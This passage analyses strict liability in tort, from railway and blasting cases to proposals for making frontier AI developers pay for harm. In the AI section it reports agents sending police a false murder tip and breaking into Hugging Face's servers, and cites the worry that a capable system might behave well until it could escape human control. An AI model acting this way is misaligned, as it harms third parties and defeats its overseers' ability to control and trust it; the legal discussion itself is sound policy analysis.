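On January 2, 1979, the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. The state ordered Indiana Harbor Belt, the railway company that owned the yard, to clean up, which cost the company just under $1 million. The company sued Cyanamid for negligence and under strict liability.

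In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Moran, 1987), the trial judge held that shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through a residential area was abnormally dangerous. The appeal court reversed this in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (Posner, 1990). Its opinion starts from the factor about reasonable care. Acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars. Someone's carelessness had caused the leak, and the danger would have been negligible if the car had been well maintained. The court concluded that negligence law could deal with the problem and that there was no compelling reason to replace it with strict liability.

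Posner contrasted this with *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the vegetables. However careful he was, the balloonist could not have known where he would land. The way to prevent such accidents was to fly elsewhere or less often, and a balloonist who has to pay for the damage has a reason to consider both. Posner doubted that strict liability would lead to a similar change in Chicago, because the American rail network runs through big cities and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track.

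Later events make the decision look less satisfactory. When the case returned to the trial court, Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Sykes recounts that the court then refused to rule for the railway on negligence without a trial. Posner may well have been right that somebody was careless, but several companies had handled the car, and it was hard to show which was at fault. Sykes still thinks the outcome sensible, partly because the railway had agreed to handle such chemicals in its yard and so was not an innocent bystander.

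### Incentives and the number of runs

Posner's point about flying less comes from an argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). The argument separates care, which is how safely people do something, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. Courts in negligence cases examine care but mostly ignore the activity level.

Suppose a firm carries a dangerous chemical by lorry. Each run causes expected harm of 20 if the firm is careless, and care costing 2 per run cuts this to 5. The firm will take care under both negligence and strict liability, since spending 2 saves it much more than that in damages. Under negligence, a careful firm pays no damages, so each run costs it 2. Under strict liability, it also pays 5 in expected damages, so each run costs it 7. Runs worth between 2 and 7 to the firm therefore go ahead only under negligence. These runs make society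 worse off, because each costs 7 in care and expected harm whichever rule applies. On a run worth 4, for example, the firm gains 2 and its victims lose 5 on average.

Now suppose the firm has four possible runs a day, worth 12, 8, 4 and 1. Under strict liability it makes the first two, for a net benefit to society of 5 + 1 = 6. Under negligence it also makes the third, which reduces the net benefit to 3. Expected harm rises from 10 to 15 a day, even though every driver is as careful as before.

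Shavell's general version uses x for the level of care, y for the level of activity, l(x) for the expected harm per unit of activity, and a(x, y) for the activity's value to the injurer after paying for care. Society does best when a(x, y) − y·l(x) is as large as possible. A strictly liable injurer pays y·l(x) in damages, and so has a reason to maximise the same quantity. Under negligence, a careful injurer can ignore y·l(x), and keeps increasing y until one more unit brings no further benefit.

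Courts could in principle fix this by treating too many runs as careless. But a judge would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive, or how much of a chemical an industry should produce, and Shavell doubts that judges know enough to do so. The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care. If they don't consider how much a firm spends on research into safer technology, for example, a firm that expects to meet the standard will spend too little on it.

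The argument holds only if the injurer can roughly predict what it will have to pay, responds to that prospect, and has the money. It must also matter more to limit the injurer's activity than the victims'. If drivers pay for every pedestrian they hit, careful pedestrians have no reason to walk less along dangerous roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability makes most sense where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are going about their ordinary lives. Shavell thinks this helps explain why courts apply it to ultrahazardous activities and to keepers of wild animals.

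We can partly answer the worry about progress in *Brown v. Collins* with the same numbers. A strictly liable firm will still go ahead with a run worth 12, and losing a run worth less than 7 does not hold back progress. But the firm may not capture all the benefits of what it does. If a run is worth 4 to the firm and another 5 to people who pay nothing for it, society gains from the run, but a strictly liable firm will cancel it. How serious this problem is depends on the activity, and subsidizing the benefit would usually be better than letting the firm ignore the harm.

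### Fairness, loss spreading and proof

George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), argued that strict liability is a matter of justice between two people, whether or not it reduces accidents. His test is whether the risk was reciprocal. Two motorists expose each other to roughly the same danger, so neither has a complaint if the other drives carefully but still causes an accident. People on the ground, however, pose no comparable danger to a pilot overhead. If the plane falls on a house, the homeowner is entitled to compensation, however well the pilot flew.

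This argument depends on the risk being one-sided. It fits blasting and reservoirs well but the law on cars badly, because drivers endanger cyclists and pedestrians far more than the reverse, yet American courts still require proof of negligence. In the 2018 article, Shavell finds Fletcher's view unpersuasive as a reason for exempting common activities. The argument's great advantage is that it still applies when the injurer could not have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks it unfair to make a stranger bear the losses from your project will still think so even if your incentives were already perfect.

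Courts often reason that whoever benefits from a danger should bear its costs. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which Open Casebook also reprints, a contractor set off more than 100 blasts near a family's house, the closest about 100 feet away. Afterwards part of the basement floor had sunk by as much as three inches. An expert testified that blasting can damage some buildings even when it stays within federal guidelines. Maine's highest court said that the costs should not fall on "an unfortunate neighbor" and dropped its old requirement of negligence. At least 41 other states already had some form of strict liability for blasting.

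The blasting in *Dyer* was for a new public bridge, so the public benefited as well as the contractor. A contractor who expects to pay for cracked floors will charge more for the job, which passes the cost on to the people who pay for the bridge. This loss spreading turns what would be a disaster for one family into a small addition to many people's bills. It depends on the payer being able to insure or raise prices more easily than the victim can. The Maine court noted that blasters already had to carry liability insurance. In *Indiana Harbor*, where one company was suing another, loss spreading gave much less reason to prefer either side.

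Strict liability can also spare victims from having to prove fault when they cannot get the evidence. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court imposed strict liability after a petrol tanker exploded, which may have destroyed any evidence of carelessness. The leaking tank car raised a related difficulty because only the companies that had handled it knew much about how they had done so. This reason for strict liability is much weaker where good records make fault easier to prove. Victims must also still prove causation, so the family in *Dyer* had to show that the blasting, and not seventy years of ordinary settling, had moved their floor.

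Two of the Maine judges disagreed with the change. They thought the family could probably have won under the old rule, since some of the blasts had exceeded the guidelines. One quoted an earlier case in which the court called damage from careful blasting rare. If such damage is rare, strict liability changes few outcomes, though it may make each case cheaper to decide. Sykes warns that strict liability may also bring more cases, because more victims can expect to win.

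### Does no-fault payment make anyone safer?

Some of the best evidence comes from workers' compensation, under which employers pay fixed benefits for injuries at work, usually through insurance, whoever was at fault. In exchange, workers mostly give up the right to sue. American states set benefits at different levels, so Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi could test whether jobs were less deadly where benefits were higher. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), they combined survey data on individual workers with federal records of deaths at work, and allowed for other differences between workers and industries. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the death rate at work would be as much as a third higher.

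Deaths are a better measure of workplace safety than injuries. Generous benefits encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored, so claims can rise even while workplaces become safer. Benefits don't inflate the number of deaths in this way. A plausible cause of the result is that insurers charge large employers according to their own record of claims, so a large employer saves money by preventing deaths.

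But states did not set their benefits at random. A state with generous benefits may also have stronger unions or stricter inspectors, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove their influence. The headline figure also depends on a long extrapolation, because Moore and Viscusi had no state without a system to observe. And the study compares higher no-fault payments with lower ones, rather than strict liability with negligence.

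Studies of the early twentieth century, when states switched from negligence to workers' compensation, come closer to that comparison, but their results conflict. James Chelius, in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), found that deaths from machinery fell after the switch. Price Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that deaths in coal mines rose. A likely explanation is that miners worked with little supervision and controlled much of their own risk, so paying them for accidents reduced their caution more than it increased their employers'. That would fit Shavell's point about victims.

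On balance, the evidence suggests that making businesses pay for harm even when they are not at fault can save lives if they control the danger. But this evidence comes from frequent accidents, which give insurers plenty of claims to base prices on. We can infer much less from it about a disaster that a firm might cause once or never.

### When the firm cannot pay

A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be safe. If a firm with $100 million runs a plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year. But the firm can lose only the $100 million it has, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year, a hundredth of the expected harm.

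Suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $1 million a year. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50,000, so the firm has no financial reason to do it. If the plant earns $2 million a year, liability also gives the firm no reason to close it, even though the expected harm is $10 million a year. The same problem may arise with large companies if they can put a dangerous business into a small subsidiary with few assets for victims to claim.

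Strict liability can do worse than negligence here. If a cheaper precaution also halved the risk but cost $80,000, it would save the firm only $50,000 under strict liability, so the firm would skip it. Under negligence, a firm that takes every precaution the court requires isn't liable at all. If this were the only one required, taking it would save the firm the full $100,000, so the firm would take it. Neither rule would get the firm to spend $1 million. Negligence does not always have this advantage. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money.

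### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

One remedy is to require the firm to insure against the whole $10 billion. A fair premium would be about $10 million a year, so a plant earning $2 million would close. If the insurer can check that the firm has taken the $1 million precaution, it can cut the premium by $5 million, so the firm will want to take the precaution. But if the insurer can't tell how careful the firm is, compulsory insurance can make things worse, because the firm no longer risks its own $100 million. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that can't judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Insurers can more easily verify that a safety device is in place.

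Governments can instead refuse to let a firm operate unless it has enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that should operate. A small chemical company might be able to pay for the expected harm from its plant every year but not own enough to cover the worst accident. Insurance lets such a firm stay in business if an insurer will sell it a policy.

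In the 1950s, private insurers would not sell US nuclear operators enough cover, because they had no record of reactor accidents from which to set a price and the worst case was more than they could cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Henson (2024) describes the present scheme in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. Each reactor operator must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every licensed US operator must contribute up to a fixed amount to a second layer of cover. If the accident is serious enough, operators also give up their usual legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps the total that operators have to pay. The two layers together came to roughly $16 billion in 2024.

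The second layer addresses the judgment-proof problem by drawing on the whole industry, which has the billions of dollars that a single operator may lack. It also gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up a joint institute that inspects and rates plants. Shared liability was probably one motive, although the fear that another accident would turn the public against all of them may have been enough on its own.

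Critics object that the cap subsidises the hazard. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the operators would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the cap and accepted a finding that the power plants in dispute would probably not have been built without it. One could conclude from this that the Act made a valuable industry possible, or that the industry could not cover its own costs.

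The subsidy may be fairly small. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office put it at probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. But any such figure depends on the chance of a very rare accident, which nobody knows well. There may be good reasons to subsidise nuclear power, such as cleaner air, but a liability cap is a strange way to do it because it gives the most help to the plants that could do the most damage.

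## Should AI developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless?

Several American law professors want courts or legislatures to make developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, pay for harm their models cause even if the developers took every reasonable precaution. The law already treats blasting in much the same way. The proposal gained political support in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes one in which an Anthropic research agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have arrested someone on false information.

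### What strict liability would add

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made one of the best-known arguments for strict liability for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he expects courts in negligence cases to check whether a developer ran the usual tests and installed the usual safeguards, but probably not whether it should have trained and released a model it understood poorly. A developer that takes these steps would then probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

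This is Shavell's point about activity levels, and its premise seems to hold for AI. A developer decides how capable to make its next model, how many agents to run and what to connect them to. These decisions may well affect the danger more than the care it takes with each agent. Weil perhaps exaggerates how far standard practice protects a developer, since courts can find a whole industry careless, as they did with tugboats that had no radios. But a judge willing to say that a tug needed a radio may still hesitate to say that a company should have waited two years before training a model.

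The difficulty of proving fault applies less fully to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model law from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs. That is true of outsiders, but AI agents can leave much better records than an exploding petrol tanker does. At Hugging Face, investigators could read tens of thousands of the agents' messages, though only because OpenAI let them. A rule forcing developers to hand over such records would solve much of this problem without strict liability.

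Fletcher's argument about one-sided risk fits some victims better than others. A hospital that loses power because of somebody else's AI agent posed no comparable danger to the developer and may have gained nothing from the agent. A software company that runs thousands of similar agents has a weaker complaint.

### Would frontier AI count as abnormally dangerous?

Frontier AI does not easily satisfy any part of the test in section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which requires that an activity be uncommon and create a foreseeable, highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care.

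*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. Models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, and the safeguards on such complex models are bound to be imperfect. The Hugging Face attack, which Porcaro calls a perfect example, is a rather poor one because OpenAI was testing its agents with few safeguards. The attack is good evidence of what agents can do when a developer is careless. In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner rejected strict liability because someone's carelessness had caused the leak.

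Weil argues more persuasively that nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer might apply the best existing safeguards and still not prevent an attack. Anthropic made a similar admission in a letter to California lawmakers, which described AI safety as a young field where best practices are still "the subject of original scientific research". A chatbot's everyday mistakes may not meet the test, because reasonable care may leave a fairly ordinary level of risk. The argument is much stronger for catastrophes, because a court can treat even an unlikely risk as highly significant when the harm would be enormous.

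Henson argues, in part, that AI is so unpredictable that victims would struggle to show what a careful developer should have foreseen. That argument would be awkward under section 20, which covers only foreseeable risks, but Henson uses the six older factors. In any case, a developer that publicly warns about AI-assisted cyberattacks can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

Henson's main example is a widely used tool that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured white patients over Black ones. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed a bias of this kind in 2019. They traced it to the use of past spending as a measure of medical need, and found that a better measure removed most of it. The example is not a convincing case for strict liability, because negligence law can deal with the problem if more careful design would have fixed it. Henson proposes strict liability only for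 some AI, and only for harm to people, land and personal property.

Whether frontier AI is uncommon depends on how a court describes the activity. Only a few companies train such models, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are all deploying AI agents. An activity can also count as common when only one company does it. A single gas company, for example, can fall outside strict liability if its pipes run under the whole town. Henson would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon in the case of AI. That would be a sensible reform if Shavell is right that popularity does not make an activity safer, but it would change the law.

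For now, the biggest obstacle is probably the requirement of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, copied data and ran code on somebody else's servers. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally not applied the doctrine to data theft or financial loss, but thinks they could extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical damage. Injuries from an attack that switched off ventilators would already meet the requirement. The limit is fairly well justified, because if an agent disables a payments company for a day, thousands of shops may lose sales, and nobody could easily estimate the total loss in advance.

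Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He is probably right. A legislature could settle the question directly by naming the activity and the kinds of harm that strict liability would cover.

The Future of Life Institute's draft bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make some AI developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. It applies to general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.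 The totals can come from one event or build up over twelve months.

These thresholds limit the rule to the harms for which the argument about residual risk is strongest, but those are also the harms that developers are least able to pay for. A large developer could pay for $1 billion of damage, but hardly for a pandemic. If its agents did $900 million of damage, victims would still have to rely on negligence or another existing claim, even though the company could pay that sum and would very much want to avoid it.

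### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes. A company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages, so killing two million would cost it no more. Nobody could collect damages if everyone died, because there would be nobody left to sue.

Weil's solution is for courts to charge developers punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, when a less serious harm shows that their system is dangerous. Weil imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and, after struggling to recruit patients honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer can afford to compensate these patients, but the case also shows that it released a system that will deceive and coerce people. The court would add punitive damages for the risk that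 such a system would do something far worse.

We can work out how large the extra amount should be. Let *p* be the annual chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *K* the most that the developer and its insurers could pay. The expected harm that ordinary damages leave uncovered is then *p*(*H* − *K*) a year. If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, the annual chance of a near miss is roughly *np*. For the expected punitive damages to equal the uncovered harm, each near miss must cost the developer

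*D* = (*H* − *K*) / *n*.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, *H* is $10 trillion and the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose also that the developer and its insurers could pay $50 billion. If it only ever had to pay after a catastrophe, its expected bill would be $500,000 a year. Near-miss damages change this a great deal, but only if near misses are common:

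| | 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | 10 near misses per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a near miss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Punitive damages needed for each | $9.95 billion | $995 billion |
| Most the developer could pay | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected punitive damages a year | $99.5 million | $5 million |

With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the developer would be liable for almost all the expected harm, so it would be worth spending $20 million a year to halve the risk. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, it would be liable for about a twentieth of that harm, and the same precaution would save it less than $3 million. Weil uses the same two ratios to make this point, and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve advanced models before release, as they do with drugs.

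The many incidents of 2026 may suggest that near misses are common. But making developers pay for near misses only helps prevent a catastrophe if the systems involved resemble those that would cause one. Weil notes that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce few warnings, and a developer that trained away its models' clumsier misbehaviour might pay less in damages without making a catastrophe any less likely.

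American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which may be missing when an AI system does harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the manipulated patients had lost $5 million between them, the award in the table would be 1,990 times their compensation. A legislature could try to avoid these limits by calling the payment a charge for creating risk, perhaps payable to the state, but somebody would still have to estimate *p*, *H* and *n*.

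Weil also proposes that regulators require developers to buy insurance, which would raise *K* and give insurers a reason to examine a model before it does any harm. Regulators would have to estimate the largest harm a particular system was likely to cause in order to set the amount of cover, and insurers would need similar estimates to price the policy. Nobody can make either estimate well yet, so Weil wants more research on testing models and measuring their risks.

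Henson also favours compulsory insurance, but would copy the Price-Anderson Act's two layers of nuclear cover and limit what companies pay in total, to encourage the industry's growth. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes companies' incentive to prevent the worst ones. The objection seems right, though victims would still be better off with prompt payment from a capped scheme than with a court judgment against a bankrupt company.

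### Standards of care and defective products

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that many laws apply only to someone who meant to do harm or knew they were doing it. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape these laws by having a program do what an employee would otherwise have done. Ayres and Balkin think the law should hold AI agents to objective standards, which concern conduct rather than states of mind. In practice, the people and companies behind the agents would have to meet those standards. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

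Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story has to prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This protects journalists, who might otherwise be too frightened to write about powerful people. A chatbot cannot be frightened out of speaking, so if one invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would treat it more like a badly designed product and consider whether the companies that made it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

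Ayres and Balkin's proposal deals well with one weakness in the nonprofit LASST's suit over Hugging Face, which relies on a statute about people who "knowingly" break into computers. Under an objective standard, what OpenAI knew about the agents' whereabouts that week would not matter. Ayres and Balkin count strict liability as one such standard, so they are not wholly opposed to it. But if courts choose reasonable care instead, people harmed by a careful developer's AI will still get no compensation.

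A court could also apply the standard of care to the agent's own conduct. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed something like this in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), for machines that take over work people used to do. If an agent broke into a company's servers, its developer would have to pay because a careful person would not have broken in. The victim would not need to show that anyone at the developer made a mistake. If an AI doctor missed a disease that no competent human doctor would have spotted, nobody would have to pay. Employers are already liable for their employees' carelessness in much the same way. The approach seems attractive for agents that do familiar jobs, but it is harder to apply to something no human does, such as coordinating hundreds of copies of oneself.

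*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes imposing strict liability in all cases. One good argument for that position is that holding only the operators of machines strictly liable can make the machines look more expensive than the more dangerous people they replace. Suppose human drivers do $100,000 of harm per million miles, but victims can prove fault for only $40,000 of it, and a robot taxi does $50,000 of harm over the same distance. If only the robot's operator is strictly liable, it pays $50,000 while the human drivers pay $40,000. Making both strictly liable would remove the distortion, but legislatures are unlikely to impose that on millions of voters who drive.

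This objection is strong against strict liability for all AI, but much weaker against a rule for frontier developers. When OpenAI ran hundreds of tireless AI hackers at once, it was not competing with a human workforce that could do the same.

Others think the existing rules are adequate. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability makes the usual causation requirement impossible to meet. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed.

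Product liability is a compromise between negligence and full strict liability. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim can't show who made the mistake. But when the complaint is about the design, many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), the group's alternative model law, would give courts a list of factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective, because the old rules were written for physical goods and have produced inconsistent results for software. The institute's summary (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably.

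This approach would work well when a company has left out a safeguard its competitors use, because a competitor's product is the alternative design. It would work less well for a failure that nobody knows how to prevent, such as a hidden tendency that comes from training. If every available model has the same tendency, a court might find that none of them is defective, even though all are dangerous.

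### Useful models, open weights and long supply chains

Weil argues that strict liability would not hold back AI whose benefits exceed its risks, because developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down.

The reply assumes that developers can charge for most of the good they do. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. A strictly liable developer might therefore hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because it would have to pay for the harm but would earn only part of the value of the good. Competition has the opposite effect, since a company racing its rivals may release a model too early. This objection to strict liability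 seems strongest for something like free medical advice, which helps many people and occasionally harms one. It is weaker for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the harm could easily exceed all the benefits, including those that nobody pays for.

Developers who publish their model's weights have their own reasons to object to strict liability. They can't see what people do with the model, switch it off or charge riskier users more, and they may earn nothing from it. Kahn lists damage to open-source development among the main drawbacks of strict liability. The Future of Life Institute still proposes making these developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those that modified versions cause.

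Losing control of a model after publishing its weights is a weak excuse, because the developer chose to publish them while it still had full control. Liability has to influence that one decision, since the developer mostly can't take precautions afterwards. Strict liability might stop any company with enough money to be worth suing from openly releasing the most capable models. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous the models are. A developer abroad with no assets in the victim's country could ignore the judgment, and Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's awards.

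Weil also describes a harm that liability can't address. If a company publishes a powerful model, its rivals may rush out products made with less care to keep up. Someone injured by a rival's product cannot realistically sue the company whose model prompted the rush.

Even with closed models, several companies may have contributed to the same harm. For example, a developer might train a model, a software firm might build an agent around it, and a hospital might connect the agent to its equipment. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is legally unsettled whether AI companies must prevent their models from helping to cause harm, and whether users are partly responsible for the instructions they give.

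Joint and several liability would help the victim by allowing them to collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then recover shares from the others. If the developer is 70 percent responsible and the hospital 30 percent, but the hospital is bankrupt, the developer pays everything. Porcaro would apply this rule to the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it. The Future of Life Institute would apply it only among frontier developers, exempting deployers and users, and cancelling contracts that make them cover a developer's losses.

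The exemption protects small firms from large ones, but it goes too far. The hospital decides whether a person checks what the agent does to a patient's drug pump, and it has less reason to arrange that check if only the developer has to pay. The hospital can still be liable for negligence under other laws, which gives it some reason to do so. Kahn also warns that strict liability could lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do their work itself.

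A more serious objection is that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating or disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan makes this argument in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, arguing that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover and explain risks that nobody else understands. Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some ways perverse, and favours regulation before harm occurs, with a role for government bodies or neutral experts.

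Negligence may discourage companies from documenting dangers more than strict liability does. An internal memo warning of a danger is strong evidence that a company was careless, so a company that fears negligence claims has a reason not to write it. Under strict liability, the company pays with or without the memo, and the memo might help it prevent the harm. But both rules discourage a company from revealing harm that outsiders have not noticed. Anthropic found the false police tip only when it searched old records months later, and a company that did not search might never have been held responsible. Weil's near-miss damages would make this problem much worse, since admitting to $5 million of damage could cost $10 billion. Such damages would probably need to be combined with strict reporting duties and large penalties for concealment.

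Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses a gentler approach, in which developers get some legal protection in return for outside audits and disclosure. It also considers no-fault funds that would pay victims quickly. Such a fund would help victims when the responsible firm is small or hard to identify, but it would do little for safety unless riskier firms paid more into it.

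These objections favour a limited rule. Strict liability makes most sense when a frontier developer's model seriously harms strangers and the developer can pay or insure. For everyday mistakes, product liability or a standard of care, with better access to evidence, would probably damage useful services less. Neither approach can do much about harms too large for anyone to pay for, so those seem to need some kind of control before release.

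### The European Union's two directives

The European Union (EU) has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and so AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

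The directive makes it easier to prove a case against a manufacturer that holds all the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose that evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

Several limits matter for AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of data they do not use for work. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could be very important when the defect is a hidden tendency in a model, although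 member states may remove it for some products.

Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive if a similar attack happened next year, because it is a company and the agents came from a test rather than a product on the market.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims suing for fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what the system did. It would not have introduced strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

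In October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament over whether this was a mistake. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which had yet to take effect.

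The EU already treats software much like a phone charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is slightly off. But she also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI, where there is a real gap. Kokalari's warning against piling up rules is fair, but the AI Act mainly regulates companies and lets authorities fine them. It does not give someone hacked by an AI agent a right to compensation.

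### Drafts in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human being "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is a little too broad as a general claim, since a victim can still sue for negligence, but it describes the problem with the hacking statute well.

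Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is a standard of care, so a developer with good safeguards could meet it even if an agent escaped.

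The draft CLAIM Act goes further and would make developers responsible for harm their agents do, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 (press release, carried by Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue, which matters because a bystander like Hugging Face has no contract with the developer to rely on.

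The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, has one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Liability for unintended actions fits the Hugging Face attack much better than a statute about knowing break-ins does. Combining liability with inspection also partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection, since evaluators on site could find problems that a company would rather not look for.

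Congress has also considered product liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act of 2025 defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI product. A firm that adapts somebody else's model could therefore be liable alongside the original developer. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reportedly suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His support might make a law easier to pass. A framework that made developers pay even when they had taken care would resemble Trahan's draft, but one that capped their payments or blocked suits under state law could leave victims worse off than they are now.

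## How does the law deal with dangerous animals and their keepers?

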